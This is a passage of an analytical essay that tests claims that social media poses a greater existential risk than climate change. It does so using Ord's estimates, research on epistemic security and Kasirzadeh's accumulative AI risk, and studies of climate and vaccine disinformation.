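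But the result depends heavily on the estimate of total risk. If we start from the superforecasters' 1 per cent instead of Ord's 1 in 6, the same 1 per cent cut lowers the risk by only 1 in 10,000. The result also depends on which dangers social media makes worse. Ord's figures for nuclear war and climate change add up to 1 in 500, so raising both by 1 per cent would add only 1 in 50,000. For the increase to reach 1 in 600, social media would have to make AI or engineered pandemics more dangerous, since those make up most of Ord's total.

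This is a problem for Lanier's prediction that we would fail to meet the challenge of climate change. If blocking climate action were the only way social media endangered humanity, it could not add more risk than climate change itself poses.

It is also unclear what the "minimum" means for social media. It could be no social media at all, or the same platforms with chronological feeds. Having no social media would remove the lies spread on it, but also the warnings and protest movements. A chronological feed can contain more untrustworthy posts than a ranked one, as it did in the 2020 Facebook experiment. Social media could even make catastrophe less likely overall, in which case it would be what the EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* calls a security factor.

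Finally, this measure favours broad factors. "Human carelessness" would outrank every item in Ord's table, since a perfectly careful species would avoid most of them, but knowing that wouldn't help a government decide what to do. "A lack of shared truth" has some of the same vagueness. "Facebook's recommendations of extremist groups" is specific enough to fix, but probably much too small to account for 1 per cent of total existential risk.

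### Climate change is a risk factor too

The comparison between 1 in 600 and 1 in 1,000 is unfair because it includes all of social media's effects on other dangers but only the direct effects of climate change. Droughts, failed harvests and migration caused by climate change could make wars more likely and leave governments with less money and patience for other problems.

In 2019 Katharine Mach and colleagues asked 11 experts on climate and conflict how much the climate had contributed to armed conflict within countries over the past century. The experts' best estimates ranged from 3 to 20 per cent of the risk. They thought poverty and weak governments mattered much more, but they expected the climate's influence to grow as the world warms. The World Bank has estimated that climate change could make up to 216 million people move within their own countries by 2050.

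These findings concern civil wars and internal migration, which are a long way from nuclear war. For the sake of argument, though, suppose that climate change is responsible for 5 per cent of the existential risk from war between great powers:

| | Direct risk | Added through great-power war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,200 | about 1 in 545 |

The estimated risk from climate change is now slightly higher than the 1 in 600 we invented for social media. Adding one more assumption reversed the order, so a ranking built this way depends almost entirely on the numbers we choose.

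The superforecasters put the chance of an extinction that would not have happened without climate change at 1 per cent. This estimate includes indirect effects and measures almost the same thing as Ord's formula. It is six times the illustrative figure for social media. It is probably too high, as the forecasters' own comments suggest, but there is no such estimate for social media.

The two contributions can also overlap. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and share the Indus, which is partly fed by melting glaciers. In April 2025, after a terrorist attack, India suspended the treaty that divides the river's water. The two countries fought for four days in May, while television channels and social media accounts spread false reports of battles and destroyed ports. Climate change didn't cause that conflict. But if a future war over the river would become nuclear only with both a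 water shortage and a false report, preventing either would keep it from becoming nuclear, and Ord's formula would attribute the full risk of that nuclear war to climate change and again to social media. The contributions of all risk factors can therefore add up to more than the total risk.

### The academic versions

Several researchers have made Harris's argument more carefully than the film does. Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* that a democracy without *epistemic security* would struggle to act together in a pandemic or on climate change. A society has epistemic security when it can reliably protect the ways it produces, distributes and judges information.

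Seger and colleagues describe an attention economy in which people favour what gets noticed over what is true. They also find that closed communities form easily and last, and that new technology makes it harder to tell which sources deserve trust. Their account is better than the film's because it doesn't depend on an all-powerful algorithm. A rumour in a WhatsApp group can damage epistemic security, just as a ranked feed can.

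They held workshops in which experts worked through invented crises. Tech Policy Press' *Why crisis resilience depends on epistemic security* describes a follow-up that also used invented crises. Such exercises are good for finding weak points that nobody had thought of, but they can't show how often those weak points cause a real response to fail. International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security* points out that good information is also easier to spread than ever, so in theory our capacity to respond to a crisis is high. The difficulty is getting people to recognise and use good information.

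*Stewardship of global collective behavior* (Bak-Coleman, Bergstrom and colleagues, 2021) compares the problem with climate change more directly. The researchers want the study of collective behaviour to become a "crisis discipline", like climate science or conservation, in which scientists advise governments without waiting to fully understand the system. Bak-Coleman went further in remarks published by the Santa Fe Institute, warning that the world may have about ten years to deal with the climate but "far less time to sort out our social systems".

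His claim is about which problem to fix first, and it is hard to check because he didn't say what would happen if we missed the deadline. More than five years have passed, and hardly anyone would say we have fixed our social systems. Governments have still both passed and repealed climate laws in that time.

Cheong and Jones called for people to shrink their social networks at once. In *Reply to Cheong and Jones*, Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom (2021) answered that there was no reason to think a hasty restructuring would reduce existential risk, because sudden shocks to complex systems are a well-known cause of cascading failure. This is a problem for anyone who thinks we must deal with social media first, because if we don't know what it is doing to us, we may not understand it well enough to repair it quickly.

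The fullest map of the route from feeds to catastrophe is by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. Their main route through politics has four steps:

1. Recommendation systems make the public more polarised.
2. Voters elect representatives who are less willing to compromise.
3. Parliaments pass fewer laws on important problems.
4. Existential risks go unaddressed.

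They add that a public that believes conspiracy theories will follow health advice less closely in a pandemic, and that people can't limit warming if they don't agree it is dangerous.

Each step is plausible, but the paper proposes a hypothesis without testing it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately leave out most of the technology's benefits, and they call conclusions about the relative size of the risks in their diagram "speculative at best". They support the first step partly with a list of harms kept by the Center for Humane Technology, so to that extent the paper repeats the film's argument without confirming it. They also tentatively suggest that rivalry between states deserves particular attention, since it affects five of the six sources of risk they consider.

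Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, offers an answer to the complaint that the film never explains how chaos becomes permanent. Kasirzadeh argues that many smaller harms from AI could build up, as greenhouse gases do, until society is so fragile that it collapses permanently after an ordinary shock. Most people who write about existential risk from AI imagine a single decisive disaster instead.

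In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, a cyberattack cuts off power on three continents after years of manipulation, surveillance and job losses have weakened trust and the economy. Markets crash, and people who have spent years reading propaganda about each other riot and obstruct the repairs. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Social media would be only partly to blame for such a catastrophe, because manipulative recommendation systems are just one of the causes.

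A simple model shows what the accumulating version requires. Suppose a society suffers s units of damage each year and repairs a fraction h of whatever damage it has. Damage then settles at:

long-run damage = s ÷ h

If society suffers 2 units of new damage in each period (s) and repairs 10 per cent of the total (h), damage levels off at 20. A society that collapses at 50 would survive unless s more than doubled or h fell below 4 per cent, so a steady stream of harm isn't enough by itself to cause collapse. The film's claim that society becomes "incapable of healing itself" implies that h falls as damage grows, but the evidence for that is poor. Societies have responded to some of the harm. For example, Germany reduced attacks on refugees with a law about online hate, and YouTube changed its recommendations after people complained.

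Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more connected, as Covid-19 showed by disrupting every country within months. That is true, but the pandemic also showed that a connected world can be resilient. Trade, governments and power grids survived, and scientists used their international connections to produce vaccines within a year.

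### Does social media hold back climate action?

Climate change is a good test of step 6. False beliefs about it do almost no harm to the person who holds them, since one person's vote or car makes no noticeable difference to the temperature. By Robert Wiblin's reasoning about voters, we should therefore expect people to believe whatever they like about it.

The film's own evidence on the subject is Justin Rosenstein's claim that people who type "climate change is" into Google will see the phrase completed as a hoax in some cities and as a cause of environmental destruction in others, depending on where they are and what Google knows about their interests. This is plausible, since Google explained in 2020 that its suggestions come from real searches and can vary with location and a user's past searches. But the film doesn't report a systematic test, and the suggestions change over time.

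The claim is also weaker evidence than it seems. In 2015, researchers led by Chloe Kliman-Silver compared Google's search results across many American locations and found large differences for searches such as "school" or "coffee" but much smaller ones for controversial subjects. Someone who clicks on the suggestion "climate change is a hoax" may not believe it and may only want to know why people say so. And if Google suggests the phrase more often in one town because more people there search for it, the suggestion partly reflects opinions they already held.

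There is better evidence that false messages about the climate can change minds. Tobia Spampatti and colleagues (2023) showed real examples of climate disinformation to people in 12 countries. Belief in climate change fell by 0.16 standard deviations, and positive feelings about climate action fell by 0.33. Both effects are larger than those most of the feed experiments found on feelings about political parties. However, participants read the messages close together and answered questions soon afterwards, whereas an ordinary feed would mix them with unrelated posts.

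The International Panel on the Information Environment, a body of researchers loosely modelled on the IPCC, reviewed 300 studies in *Information Integrity about Climate Science* (2025). It concluded that misleading information is obstructing and delaying the response to climate change. It also found that misleading claims have shifted from denying that the planet is warming to attacking the solutions, for example by calling wind and solar power unreliable.

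The review is good evidence that organised deception exists and that social media helps spread it, but weaker evidence of how much delay social media causes. Counting false posts and identifying who sent them does not show which laws would have passed without those posts. The panel also blames fossil fuel companies, politicians and governments, which can use newspapers, advertisements and lobbyists as well as social media.

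Bernstein Network quotes Jennifer Jacquet, one of Bak-Coleman's co-authors, as saying that even the mainstream media give climate disinformation too much space and that digital media are worse. If so, social media should be judged by how much it adds to a problem that already existed.

In the United States, partisan division over climate change began well before Facebook. In the late 1990s, Gallup found that Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to say that the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008 the gap was more than 30 points. Facebook reached its first 100 million users worldwide that August, so it can't have caused most of the split. Bipartisan agreement has also delayed climate action. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that spared developing countries from emissions limits.

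There is better evidence that lobbying obstructs climate laws than that social media does. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped American emissions, but the Senate never passed it. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) estimated that lobbying by companies lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, from 55 to 42 per cent. Nobody has a comparable estimate for the effect of social media on any climate law. Governments also delay because cutting emissions costs their own countries money now, while most of the benefit goes to other countries later. China, the largest emitter, blocks Facebook, YouTube and X, and its government doesn't need its citizens' agreement to build coal plants or solar farms.

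The clearest case of social media delaying a climate policy is probably the yellow vest movement in France. Drivers angry about fuel taxes used Facebook groups to organise roadblocks across the country in November 2018, and within weeks the government abandoned a tax increase planned for January. But many of the protesters had a reasonable complaint about the cost of driving in places with no trains, which didn't depend on any false belief about the climate. Greta Thunberg's school strike, which began in August 2018, also spread through social media, and by September 2019 millions of people were marching for faster action on climate change. Neither the opposition to the fuel tax nor the campaign for faster action would have grown so quickly without the platforms.

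Countries have made progress on climate change while their people used social media. Britain generated about 40 per cent of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal power station in 2024. In between, it had a years-long fight over Brexit, much of it online. During that fight, in June 2019, the House of Commons approved a legal target of net-zero emissions without a vote. The European Union made its own net-zero target binding in 2021, as did South Korea, whose citizens are among the most connected in the world.

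Some of these laws have reduced emissions. Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser (2020) compared 133 countries and estimated that climate laws passed since 1999 had cut the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2016 by 5.9 billion tonnes, around a sixth of that year's fossil fuel emissions. Ord also credits deliberate action with part of the fall in climate risk.

This evidence rules out Harris's strict claim that other problems can't be solved until social media is fixed. The weaker claim, that social media makes them harder to solve, could still be true, because countries might have done more with better feeds. The American experience gives the weaker claim some support. Congress passed its largest climate law in 2022 without any Republican votes, and Republicans repealed much of it three years later. In Britain, the Conservative leader promised in 2025 to repeal the Climate Change Act, which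 her party had once supported. A law that only one side wants may not last, and anything that deepens the division makes repeal more likely.

Feeds might also do harm by hiding how much people agree. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 130,000 people in 125 countries and found that 69 per cent would give 1 per cent of their income to fight global warming, but that people thought only 43 per cent of their fellow citizens would. The survey can't show what causes this mistake, but the Bluesky trial found that engagement-based ranking can give people a false picture of one another. Someone who thinks the neighbours don't care has less reason to act. For climate policy, hiding agreement may matter more than persuading people that warming is a hoax.

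### Pandemics and AI

Any risk that social media adds by worsening climate change is already part of the climate risk, so social media can be the greater risk only if it also adds to other dangers. Pandemics are the best candidate. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) combined experiments with data on what Americans saw on Facebook in early 2021. They estimated that posts casting doubt on vaccines lowered intention to get vaccinated by about 2.3 percentage points per user. Most of this effect came from material such as accurate news reports of deaths after vaccination, which readers could easily take as proof that the vaccine was to blame. Almost none came from posts that fact-checkers had marked as false.

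This is a measured effect of social media on the response to a global disaster, and the film gives no such measurement for climate change. It probably led to deaths. But more than half of the world's people had received at least one dose by the end of 2021, and an engineered pandemic bad enough to end civilisation would be far deadlier than Covid-19. Refusing a vaccine in 2021 was a small risk for a healthy 25-year-old. If a disease killed half of the people it infected, false beliefs about it would be very dangerous for the people who held them, and many would probably change their minds, though a fast-spreading disease might not give them time.

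AI matters even more to the calculation, since it makes up three fifths of Ord's total. A polarised legislature might regulate AI badly, or a distracted public might not demand regulation. To add 1 in 600 through AI and engineered pandemics together, social media would have to raise both risks by about 1.25 per cent. An effect that small is possible, but it is far too small for any existing study to detect.
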